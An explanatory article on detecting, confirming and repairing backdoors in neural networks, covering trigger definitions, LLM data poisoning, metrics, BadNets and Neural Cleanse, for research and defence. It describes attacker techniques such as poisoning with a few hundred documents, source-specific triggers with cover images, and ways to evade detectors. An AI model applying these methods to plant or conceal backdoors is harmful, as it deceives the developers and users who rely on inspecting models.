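# Testing neural networks for backdoors: clean and triggered inputs, confirmation and repair

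## What a backdoor is and what a test for one measures

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained neural network that makes it give an answer an attacker chose in advance whenever an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs the network behaves normally. The trigger may be a small patch in the corner of an image, a phrase in a prompt, a style of writing or a topic. The attacker's chosen answer, called the target behaviour, may be a fixed label, a fixed sentence or, in a model that writes programs, code with a security hole. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2017, first in image classifiers and later in large language models (LLMs), the text-generating networks behind chatbots. Some researchers call backdoors "trojans".

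In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained a small language model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. For example, if the user says the capital of Peru is Quito, the model should still answer Lima. A fraction of the training examples opened with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the target response agreed with the user, right or wrong. The trained model follows the wrong suggestion on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase, but answers correctly about 88% of the time on prompts without it, as it would with no backdoor.

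Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, put the definition formally. A language model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$ given an input $x$. A backdoored model follows a conditional policy, which depends on whether the trigger $T$ is in the input:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

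Here $p^b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^t$ is the target behaviour. Both are distributions, so a backdoor may only make insecure code more frequent rather than produce the same sentence every time. A single pair of answers is then weak evidence, and the tester has to compare rates over many pairs.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) extends the same formula to agents, which are LLMs that act through software tools. For an agent, the input $x$ can include more than a typed prompt, so the trigger can be a condition on the conversation, the documents the agent retrieves, its stored memory or its permissions. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside a different system.

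### How backdoors get in

In the research literature, attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour, and the network learns the pairing along with everything else. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents linking a trigger to gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Gibberish is a simple target behaviour, and more elaborate ones may need more examples. Still, an attacker does not need to control a fixed share of the training data, and publishing a few hundred web pages could be enough.

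An attacker can also add a backdoor to a finished model. Few organisations train their own large models, and most download one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes an attacker who takes a popular model from a public repository, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name. Attackers with write access can also alter the weights directly, without training. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) showed that a general-purpose LLM can now make such edits for them. Some backdoors don't require an attacker close to the model, because a well-meaning developer may include poisoned data by accident, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out.

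### Why an accuracy test misses it

Poisoning meant to ruin a model usually shows up in the standard performance figures, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A backdoor does not change those figures. The taxonomy's definition requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation, since users would otherwise run into it and grow suspicious. An ordinary test set is a sample of normal operation, so it contains few triggered inputs or none, and a score on it measures $p^b$ but gives almost no information about $p^t$.

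A backdoor can leave a model's accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues planted one in a model that sorted news articles into four categories, and its accuracy fell from 95.35% to 95.16%, a net loss of about 14 articles in a test set of 7,600. The share of triggered articles that the model put in the attacker's category rose from 0.58% to 100%.

### The test, step by step

A test for a backdoor starts with a set of ordinary inputs, called clean inputs, and a copy of each with the trigger added. Pairing them rules out the possibility that one set was harder than the other. The triggered set should exclude inputs whose correct answer is already the attacker's target, because a model without a backdoor would give that answer anyway. Wang and colleagues, whose target category was Sports, added their trigger only to articles about other subjects. In some of their experiments,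 Souly and colleagues also used control prompts containing a string similar to the trigger. If the behaviour appears there too, the model may be reacting to odd strings in general, or it may have learned to respond to approximate versions of the trigger, which also happens.

The tester then runs both sets through the model under the same settings and, where one exists, through a clean version of the same model for comparison. The tester then measures the output deviation, which is the difference between the two sets of answers. For a classifier, this means counting labels. Free text needs a measure that suits the behaviour. For the gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable word by word. They compared the model's continuations of 300 prompts with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text, and the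 successfully poisoned models showed increases of more than 200. For a second backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, they counted how often the language changed. Both measures were easy to choose because the researchers knew what each backdoor did. A tester who doesn't know what the backdoor does needs a more general measure, such as how far the whole distribution of outputs has shifted.

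A deviation is a reason to suspect a backdoor. To confirm it, the tester looks for the cause inside the model, in the weights or in the internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes in its inner layers as it processes an input. This is difficult because a trace of the backdoor may not be the part that makes it work. Khilar compared the weights of backdoored models with those of the clean model they came from and found that certain early layers had changed in a way that pointed to the trigger. But when Khilar reset all of those weights to their original values, the backdoor still fired on 97% of triggered prompts, so the mechanism that acted on the trigger was at least partly elsewhere in the model.

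The owner then has to decide what to do with the model. They can try to repair it by deleting suspect neurons or training it further, keep it in restricted use with a filter on its inputs or no access to sensitive tools, or reject it. Reese and colleagues consider neither detection nor repair safe on its own. A detector can always miss a backdoor. Repair reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat, even in models that had nothing wrong with them, and may weaken a backdoor without removing it.

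### Four measures

The table below uses invented counts to show how testers calculate these measures. In the example, a tester has 1,000 clean inputs, none of which belongs to the attacker's target class, and a triggered copy of each. For the last row, a detection program gives a suspicion score to each of ten backdoored and ten clean models, which makes 100 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model.

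| Measure | What the tester counts | Invented count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | clean inputs that the model handles correctly | 940 of 1,000 | 94.0% |
| False trigger rate (FTR) | clean inputs that produce the target behaviour | 8 of 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour | 970 of 1,000 | 97.0% |
| ROC-AUC | pairs in which the backdoored model gets the higher score | 91 of 100 | 0.91 |

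A high ASR alone does not show that a model has a backdoor. A broken model that gives the target label to every input would have an ASR and an FTR of 100%. An ASR well above the FTR points to a trigger. The FTR also matters to the attacker. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), a study of models that describe program code, notes that a backdoor with a low FTR is unlikely to be noticed in normal use.

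Published ASRs are not always comparable, because their definitions differ slightly and this can distort the result. The formula in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, averages over the entire test set. If there are ten equally common classes, a tenth of the inputs already belong to the target class, so a clean model would have an ASR of about 10%. Leaving those inputs out, as Wang and colleagues did, or also reporting the ASR of a clean model removes the problem.

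ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes a detector's performance across many models, not whether any one model has a backdoor. The curve plots correct alarms against false ones. The area under it is the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. ROC-AUC does not set the score at which a model should be flagged as suspicious, and that threshold matters a lot in practice. For example, suppose ten models in a repository of 10,000 have backdoors. A detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean models would produce about 500 false alarms along with the nine correct ones.

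### What the tester examines, and with what access

Model-level detection checks whether a model contains a backdoor, while input-level detection checks whether a particular input carries a trigger, usually while the model is in service. In *Prompting the Unseen*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran two input-level detectors, TeCo and SCALE-UP, on image classifiers. The detectors reached ROC-AUCs of 0.81 and 0.79 on a classifier with a simple patch backdoor, but only 0.45 and 0.51 on a clean one, which is about the same as guessing. A clean model has no special reaction to the trigger, so filtering its inputs mostly removes legitimate ones. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the model first and filtering inputs only if it has a backdoor and the owner must use it anyway.

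Access limits what either kind of detector can do. With black-box access, the tester can only send queries and read the outputs, like anyone who uses a model through a company's online service. With white-box access, the tester can also read the weights and internal activations, as with a model downloaded in full. The confirmation step described above needs white-box access, but even that doesn't guarantee that the tester will find a backdoor. Khilar cites cryptographic constructions that let an attacker who builds the weights directly hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of them. At least one of the theoretical papers Khilar discusses argues that an attacker who can only poison the training data could not hide one this well.

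### Backdoors, adversarial examples and plain mistakes

Two other things can look like a backdoor. One is ordinary error. If a classifier keeps confusing two kinds of road sign, a detector may find that a small change to the image flips the answer and wrongly flag a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that such false positives were a problem throughout TrojAI, and that the teams had to build filters to remove them. Clean accuracy and FTR help tell the two apart, since ordinary errors also occur on unmodified inputs.

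Adversarial examples are harder to distinguish from backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, after training, to fool a model by exploiting a weakness that nobody planted. The two can be impossible to tell apart from the model's outputs alone, especially when a single adversarial pattern works on many different images, as a trigger does. The TrojAI organisers tried to reduce this confusion by making their test models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, but it persisted.

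Trying a patch on clean models of the same kind gives some evidence of whether it reveals a backdoor. If the patch fools them too, it probably exploits a common weakness. If it fools only the suspect model, a backdoor becomes more likely, but every network has some weaknesses of its own, including shortcuts learned from its training data without any attacker's involvement. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. Confirmation therefore always rests on an assumption, such as that the planted feature is the strongest one in the data or that the comparison model is clean.

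### The missing trigger

The discussion so far has assumed that the tester can make triggered inputs. To do that, the tester must know the trigger, guess it or reconstruct it. When a suspect model comes from a stranger, the tester can't know the trigger and has to guess or reconstruct it.

Guessing a trigger at random is impractical because there are too many possible phrases. Khilar's model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 185,000 years. The real odds are better, because many backdoors also fire on part of their trigger. In one small model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token out of five was enough about half the time. But a trigger does not have to be a specific string. *Detecting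 Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose answers take on a political slant only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. No list of phrases covers a trigger like that, and a tester who varied one thing at a time would never see it.

When there is some reason to suspect a particular topic or phrase, educated guesses at the trigger do better, but a negative result rules out only the triggers that were tested.

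Reconstruction, or trigger inversion, means working backwards from the model to find an input change that acts as its trigger. Most methods run the model repeatedly to search for inputs that make it misbehave. Khilar's method reads the weights without running the suspect model, and its top candidate was one of the trigger's own tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main experiment. The method has to compare the suspect model with the original clean model and several harmless variants of it, and it has been shown only on small models. Khilar also built an attack against it by adding a training penalty that suppressed the pattern the method looks for. The method's top candidate was then wrong every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

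None of these problems arise when the tester knows the trigger, usually from having planted it. The tester can then measure the ASR by counting how often the trigger works. The first research on backdoors used tests of this kind.

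## A traffic-sign classifier tested with a known trigger

Research on backdoors began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a hypothetical company that pays an outside firm to train a network and then checks the network's accuracy on the company's own images. The firm is the attacker, and it has to deliver a network that passes the accuracy check but misreads any stop sign with a particular sticker on it.

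Gu and colleagues used a network that found traffic signs in road photographs and sorted them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Its training data came from a public set of 8,612 US images. They copied some of the images, pasted a sticker about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the stop sign in each copy, changed the sign's label to "speed limit", and added the copies to the training data. They trained a separate network for each of three stickers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower.

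| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | ASR on stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The overall accuracy would probably not have worried a buyer, and the flower network did slightly better than the network without a backdoor. But all three backdoored networks were worse at recognising speed-limit signs, the bomb network by 12 points. A buyer with a backdoor-free network for comparison might have noticed this by checking each class separately, but the check would not have shown that a sticker was the trigger.

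Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the attack can work on a physical sign, but one sign is too few to estimate how often it would.

In a second attack, the sticker made the network give a random wrong label to any sign. This time the researchers also showed the stickered images to a network with no backdoor, and its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because the sticker covered part of the sign. The backdoored network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. A fair test of the backdoor has to subtract the drop that the sticker causes on its own.

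### The neurons that respond to the sticker

To find the cause, Gu and colleagues looked at the last convolutional layer, the final stage that extracts visual features before the network chooses a label. They compared its average activations on clean images with those on stickered images. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, and the other neurons' activations hardly changed.

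This is suggestive, but a sticker is a visible object, and even a clean network might have neurons that respond to it. A retraining experiment gave stronger evidence. It modeled a developer who downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which fall into five classes. The developer keeps the convolutional layers and trains the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. Since the classes are new, Gu and colleagues measured the backdoor by how much it lowered accuracy.

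The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker, a loss of 13.3 points. A network retrained from a US model without a backdoor lost 2.5 points, from 72.7% to 70.2%. Roughly 11 points of the loss therefore came from the backdoor. The backdoor had far less effect than in the US network, but retraining had not removed it, and the same neurons still responded to the sticker.

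The researchers then multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 and repeated the retraining. Accuracy on stickered signs fell to 45.1%, so the neurons seem to be part of the mechanism. (The abstract's figure of a 25% drop comes from this strengthened version.) Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, so the change affected more than the backdoor.

### Pairs and control patches

A tester who knows the trigger can supplement the usual pairs of clean and triggered images with images carrying control patches, which should not set off the backdoor. A grey square of the same size and in the same place as the trigger shows how much covering part of the sign reduces accuracy. A patch with the trigger's shape but a different colour, or its colour but a different shape, shows how closely a patch must match the trigger to set off the backdoor.

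The tester should also run the control patches through a clean network, because adversarial patches can fool a network that has no backdoor. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes such patches for the edges of traffic signs. The patches still misled classifiers when printed and photographed from various distances and angles.

A suspect network may still be backdoored even if a control patch produces the target behaviour. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes how to construct substitute triggers. On each of eight backdoored models from the TrojAI programme, at least one of four substitutes had an attack success rate of 100%. Two clean models still classified more than half of the test images correctly with such patches on them.

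A backdoor attack's success can depend heavily on the trigger's exact position and appearance. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, planted a BadNets-style backdoor whose trigger was a tiny square in the corner of a small image. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Darkening it also weakened the attack sharply, but brightening it made no difference. A tester with a slightly inaccurate copy of the trigger could easily conclude that a backdoored network is safe.

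Real stickers have the same problem. In physical tests reported in *BadCLIP++* (2026), BadNets-style stickers worked much less well when the camera angle changed or the object was off centre. Attackers can train a model to respond to the trigger despite such changes. Li and colleagues did so by randomly transforming the poisoned images before training. *DETOUR* (2026) used an ordinary mug as the trigger for an object detector, with training images that showed it from several angles and at many sizes and positions. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports an attack on lane-detection software that worked with a traffic cone in four real driving scenes. It is best to test a range of positions, sizes, angles and brightness levels and report the ASR for each, since an average could hide the one combination that works.

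### One source class at a time

A trigger may also work only on some kinds of sign. An image's true class is called its source class, which was "stop" in the stop-sign attack. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied how tightly an attacker can tie a trigger to a source class, using a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes.

They first poisoned the training data with 200 triggered images from a single class. The backdoor fired on 99.6% of triggered images from that class, but also on 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. The network had mostly learned to react to the trigger, whatever sign it was on.

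They then added cover images, which are pictures from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These teach the network to ignore the trigger unless the image also shows a sign from the source class. With cover images making up 1% of the training data, the attack worked on 98.0% of triggered images from the source class. The network misclassified 4.7% of triggered images from other classes, close to its 3.5% error rate on clean images.

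A test that mixes all the classes together would barely detect this backdoor. If each of the 42 non-target classes supplied the same number of images, the network would misclassify about 7% of the triggered ones. That could be mistaken for the ordinary effect of a sticker, which lowered accuracy by eight points in the US network without a backdoor.

The TrojAI organisers used the same technique to make their test models harder to inspect. According to *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020), triggers in the programme's second and third rounds affected one, two or all source classes, in models with 5 to 25 classes. Reese and colleagues report that some triggers worked only in a certain part of the image or only in a certain colour, and that one model could contain up to four triggers with different targets. Testers should therefore record results by both source class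 and output label, even when the attacker's target seems obvious.

Testing many classes separately can produce false alarms. If a tester checks 42 classes and flags any result that chance alone would produce 5% of the time, about two classes will look suspicious even in a clean network. Retesting those classes on new photographs should remove most of the false alarms.

### A worked example

A backdoor that fires on 90% of triggered images is obvious without statistics. Statistics become useful when the effect is small, for example because the tester's copy of the sticker is slightly wrong or a repair has weakened the backdoor.

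In an invented example, a tester has 1,000 photographs of stop signs and makes three versions of each: one clean, one with the suspected trigger and one with a grey control patch. The suspect network assigns the label "speed limit" to 10 clean images, 30 control images and 80 triggered images. Compared with the clean images, the trigger adds 7 percentage points and the grey patch adds 2, so the relevant difference is 5 points.

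To see how certain that difference is, the tester compares the two patched versions of each photograph:

| | Control patch gives "speed limit" | Control patch gives another label |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger gives "speed limit"** | 20 | 60 |
| **Trigger gives another label** | 10 | 910 |

Only the 70 photographs on which the two patches led to different results contribute to the difference. Call the number where only the trigger worked $b = 60$, the number where only the control patch worked $c = 10$, and the total $n = 1{,}000$. The difference $d$ and its standard error are

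$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} = 0.050, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.0082$$

The 95% confidence interval is $d \pm 1.96 \times SE$, or about 3.4 to 6.6 percentage points. Medical researchers use the same calculation for matched patients. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, consider it adequate for more than about 50 pairs unless the counts are very lopsided. For small samples, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the "mid-p" version of a test of whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than fair coin tosses would explain.

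Pairing makes the result more precise. If the tester had used separate photographs for the two patches and obtained the same totals, the interval would have run from about 3.0 to 7.0 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons of language models for the same reason. Some questions are hard for every model, and pairing cancels out that shared difficulty.

The calculation assumes that the photographs are independent, which is often false for traffic signs. *ConFoc* (2020) notes that the German training set contains 30 images of each physical sign, so 1,000 photographs drawn from it could show as few as 34 different signs. In one reading test made up of groups of related questions, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. If the standard error here grew by the same factor,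 the interval would widen to between 0.2 and 9.8 points, which would be very weak evidence.

The remedy is to treat each physical sign as the unit and resample whole signs when estimating the error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with groups of paraphrased questions. Its method adapts one by Kaplan (2026), which included two checks that would suit a backdoor test. One compared two samples of the same model, where there is no real difference to find, and the other used cases with a known effect. For traffic signs, the tester could compare two harmless patches with each other, then run the whole procedure on a network with a deliberately planted backdoor. If the procedure finds a difference between the harmless patches or misses the planted backdoor, it needs fixing before anyone relies on its results.

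### What a clean result proves

Now suppose the tester doesn't know the trigger and simply runs a large number of ordinary images, and that none of them produces a dangerous failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This is the "rule of three", which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for side effects that no patient in a drug trial experienced. The paper warns that seeing no cases does not prove that the drug is harmless. For 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300.

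That sounds reassuring, but a trigger can be much rarer than that. If one ordinary input in 100,000 carries it, the chance that 10,000 random tests include at least one is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

The tester would need about 300,000 images for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger. Even then, a single triggered image would be easy to overlook, because a network with 90% accuracy makes about 30,000 ordinary mistakes in a test that size.

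The bigger problem is that the rule of three applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test images, and an attacker chooses the input. Suppose the backdoor fires on 90% of triggered images and one image in 100,000 in normal traffic carries the trigger. The failure rate in normal traffic is then 0.0009%, well within the tester's limit, but it is 90% when an attacker puts the sticker on a stop sign. A larger random test would only estimate the rate in normal traffic more precisely.

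The same rule is far more useful when the tester knows the trigger. If the trigger fails on all of 1,000 independent triggered images, its attack success rate is below about 0.3%. This bound applies only to the trigger, class of sign and viewing conditions tested.

Some backdoors would go undetected after any practical number of queries. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes one based on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor activates only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester with black-box access can distinguish the backdoored network from the original.

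Even with white-box access, there is no general shortcut for finding an unknown trigger. Checking that a network resists small changes to its inputs is already a hard problem. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proved that deciding whether any trigger works across a whole range of inputs is one level harder in the standard classification of computational problems, assuming the levels are distinct. The proof concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still be easy to search.

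## Neural Cleanse: working out an unknown trigger in an image classifier

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) was the first method to cover everything from detection to repair without a copy of the trigger. It detects whether an image classifier has a backdoor, identifies the label the backdoor targets, reconstructs a working trigger and uses it to repair the model. The tester needs white-box access and some correctly labelled clean images, but no triggered ones.

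Neural Cleanse looks for a label that the network will assign to any image once an unusually small patch is added. In a clean network, a single patch that makes every road sign register as a speed-limit sign usually has to cover much of the picture, because it must override the features that identify all the other signs. In a backdoored network, the trigger already sends every image to the attacker's label, so the smallest patch that does this can't be larger than the trigger. Attackers have a reason to keep triggers small, since people notice big ones.

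### Searching for the smallest patch

The tester treats each label in turn as the possible target and searches for the smallest patch that leads to it. A patch has a pattern $\Delta$, which gives its colours, and a mask $m$, which gives its shape. The mask has a value for each pixel, from 0 (leave the image alone) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). Adding the patch to an image $x$ gives a new image $x'$, whose value at row $i$, column $j$ and colour channel $c$ is

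$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Because the mask can take values between 0 and 1, the tester can improve the patch gradually by gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the patch changes. (Words can't change gradually in this way, so inversion for language models needs a different search.) For a candidate label $y_t$ and a set of clean images $X$, the search solves

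$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

The first term is the classification loss, which is large when the network $f$ does not give the patched image the label $y_t$. The second is the size of the mask, measured as the sum of its values. Without this second term, the search could paint a speed-limit sign over the whole picture. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the patch still worked on more than 99% of the clean images.

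Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each label, so a model with more labels takes longer to test. For a face recogniser with 1,283 people as labels, a search took 14.6 seconds on average and the full set took 5.2 hours. The ranking of the labels settled after about ten rounds of optimisation, so the researchers also tried running every search for only that long, then finishing the searches for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones. This took 1.3 hours and still found the attacker's label.

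### The anomaly index

The tester now has one mask size per label and must decide whether the smallest is abnormally small. The standard deviation is a poor yardstick, because one extreme value inflates it. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the sizes from their own median. If $s_i$ is the mask size for label $i$ and $\tilde{s}$ is the median size, then

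$$\text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_i\,|s_i-\tilde{s}|, \qquad \text{anomaly index}_i = \frac{|s_i-\tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags any label with an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median.

Take ten invented mask sizes for a network that reads handwritten digits:

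| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 88 | 95 | 102 | 80 | 110 | 98 | 91 | 20 | 74 | 105 |
| Distance from median | 5 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 5 | 2 | 73 | 19 | 12 |
| Anomaly index | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The median size is 93 and the median distance from it is 10.5, which the constant scales to about 15.6. The digit 7 has an index of 73 / 15.6, or 4.7, so the method flags it. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same mask would be only about 2.6 standard deviations below average, because its own size would inflate the standard deviation.

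Wang and colleagues chose a threshold of 2 because a value above it has a better than 95% chance of being an outlier. That figure applies to a single label and assumes a normal distribution. As with testing many classes of sign, some clean labels would exceed the threshold by chance, about 29 in a set of 1,283. Real mask sizes are skewed, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### Six backdoored models

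Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored classifiers. They made four using the BadNets method, with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger, covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two were face recognisers from earlier work on the "Trojan Attack", in which the attacker designs the trigger to strongly activate particular neurons. Their triggers covered 7% of the image. All six backdoors had attack success rates of at least 97%.

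Every backdoored model had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean counterpart stayed below 2. In two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged labels that the attacker had not targeted: one label in a Trojan Attack model and 23 in the face recogniser with 1,283 labels.

This was a good start, but the test included only five different clean models, because the two Trojan Attack models came from the same clean original. By the formula in the previous section, no false alarms in five independent trials is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 45%.

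### Checking the neurons

The reconstructed patches worked on more than 97.5% of images, but this is very weak evidence of a backdoor. The search optimizes for a patch that works, so it also produces one for labels that have no backdoor.

For better evidence, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer by how much more active they were on triggered images than on clean ones. The backdoor still worked when all but the top 1% of these neurons were set to zero. The researchers then compared the average activation of that top 1% on clean images, images with the reconstructed trigger and images with the true trigger.

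| Model | Size of true trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger | Activation, clean | Activation, reconstructed | Activation, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 |
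| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 |

In the first four models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the right corner and activated the backdoor neurons 74% to 89% as strongly as the true trigger. In the Trojan Attack models, the search found a different trigger that produced the same label. It was six to eleven times smaller than the true trigger, appeared elsewhere in the image and activated the neurons about half as strongly.

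The comparison can check the method, but a tester can't make it with a stranger's model because it requires the true trigger. That tester can compare the reconstructed patch only with clean images and, as in the stop-sign test, a rise in activation alone would not confirm a backdoor.

### Filtering, pruning and retraining

Wang and colleagues used the reconstructed trigger in three remedies. The first is a filter that rejects any input on which the backdoor neurons are unusually active. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered images in the four BadNets-style models. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models.

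The second remedy is pruning, which sets the output of the suspect neurons to zero. In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the ASR to almost zero and lowered clean accuracy by about five points. Pruning only the top 1% was not enough because other neurons could still carry the backdoor. The choice of layer also mattered. In the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the second-to-last layer had only 160 neurons, and pruning it lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer removed the backdoor from all four BadNets-style models and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

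Pruning failed on one of the Trojan Attack models, but a tester who had only the reconstructed trigger would have thought it had largely succeeded. After the researchers removed 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the true trigger still worked on 87.3%.

The third remedy, retraining, worked best. The researchers took a tenth of the original training images, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them while keeping the correct labels, and trained the model on the resulting set for one pass. The face recogniser for 65 people had so little training data that they used all of it. For comparison, they also retrained each model on clean images alone.

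| Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after | ASR after retraining on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% → 97.7% | 99.9% → 0.6% | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 96.5% → 92.9% | 97.4% → 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.5% → 97.9% | 97.2% → 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces, 65 people | 95.7% → 97.4% | 97.0% → 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 70.8% → 79.2% | 99.9% → 3.7% | 10.9% |
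| Trojan Attack, watermark | 71.4% → 78.8% | 97.6% → 0.0% | 0.0% |

These ASRs are for the true trigger. In the BadNets-style models, retraining with the reconstructed trigger removed the backdoor, while retraining without it barely weakened it. The Trojan Attack backdoors were fragile enough that ordinary retraining largely removed them.

### Backdoors without one small mask

Neural Cleanse assumes that one label, or at most a few, has a much smaller mask than the others. An attacker can break this assumption by using a larger trigger. In the traffic-sign model, the target label stopped standing out when Wang and colleagues made the square trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit depends on the size of the masks for innocent labels. It was 18% of the image for handwritten digits but 39% for the 1,283 faces.

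An attacker can also evade detection by targeting many labels. If five of the ten digits in the invented example had masks between 18 and 25, the median would fall to about 60, the MAD would rise, and none of the five would have an index above 0.8. In the experiments, detection became unreliable when more than 8 of 43 traffic signs or 3 of 10 digits were infected. The search still produced smaller masks for all the infected labels than for the clean ones, so a tester who looked at the mask sizes and reconstructed patches as well as the index could have noticed the infection.

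Several triggers for the same label are less of a problem. When the researchers planted nine square triggers in different positions, one run of Neural Cleanse found and repaired only one of them, but three runs reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%.

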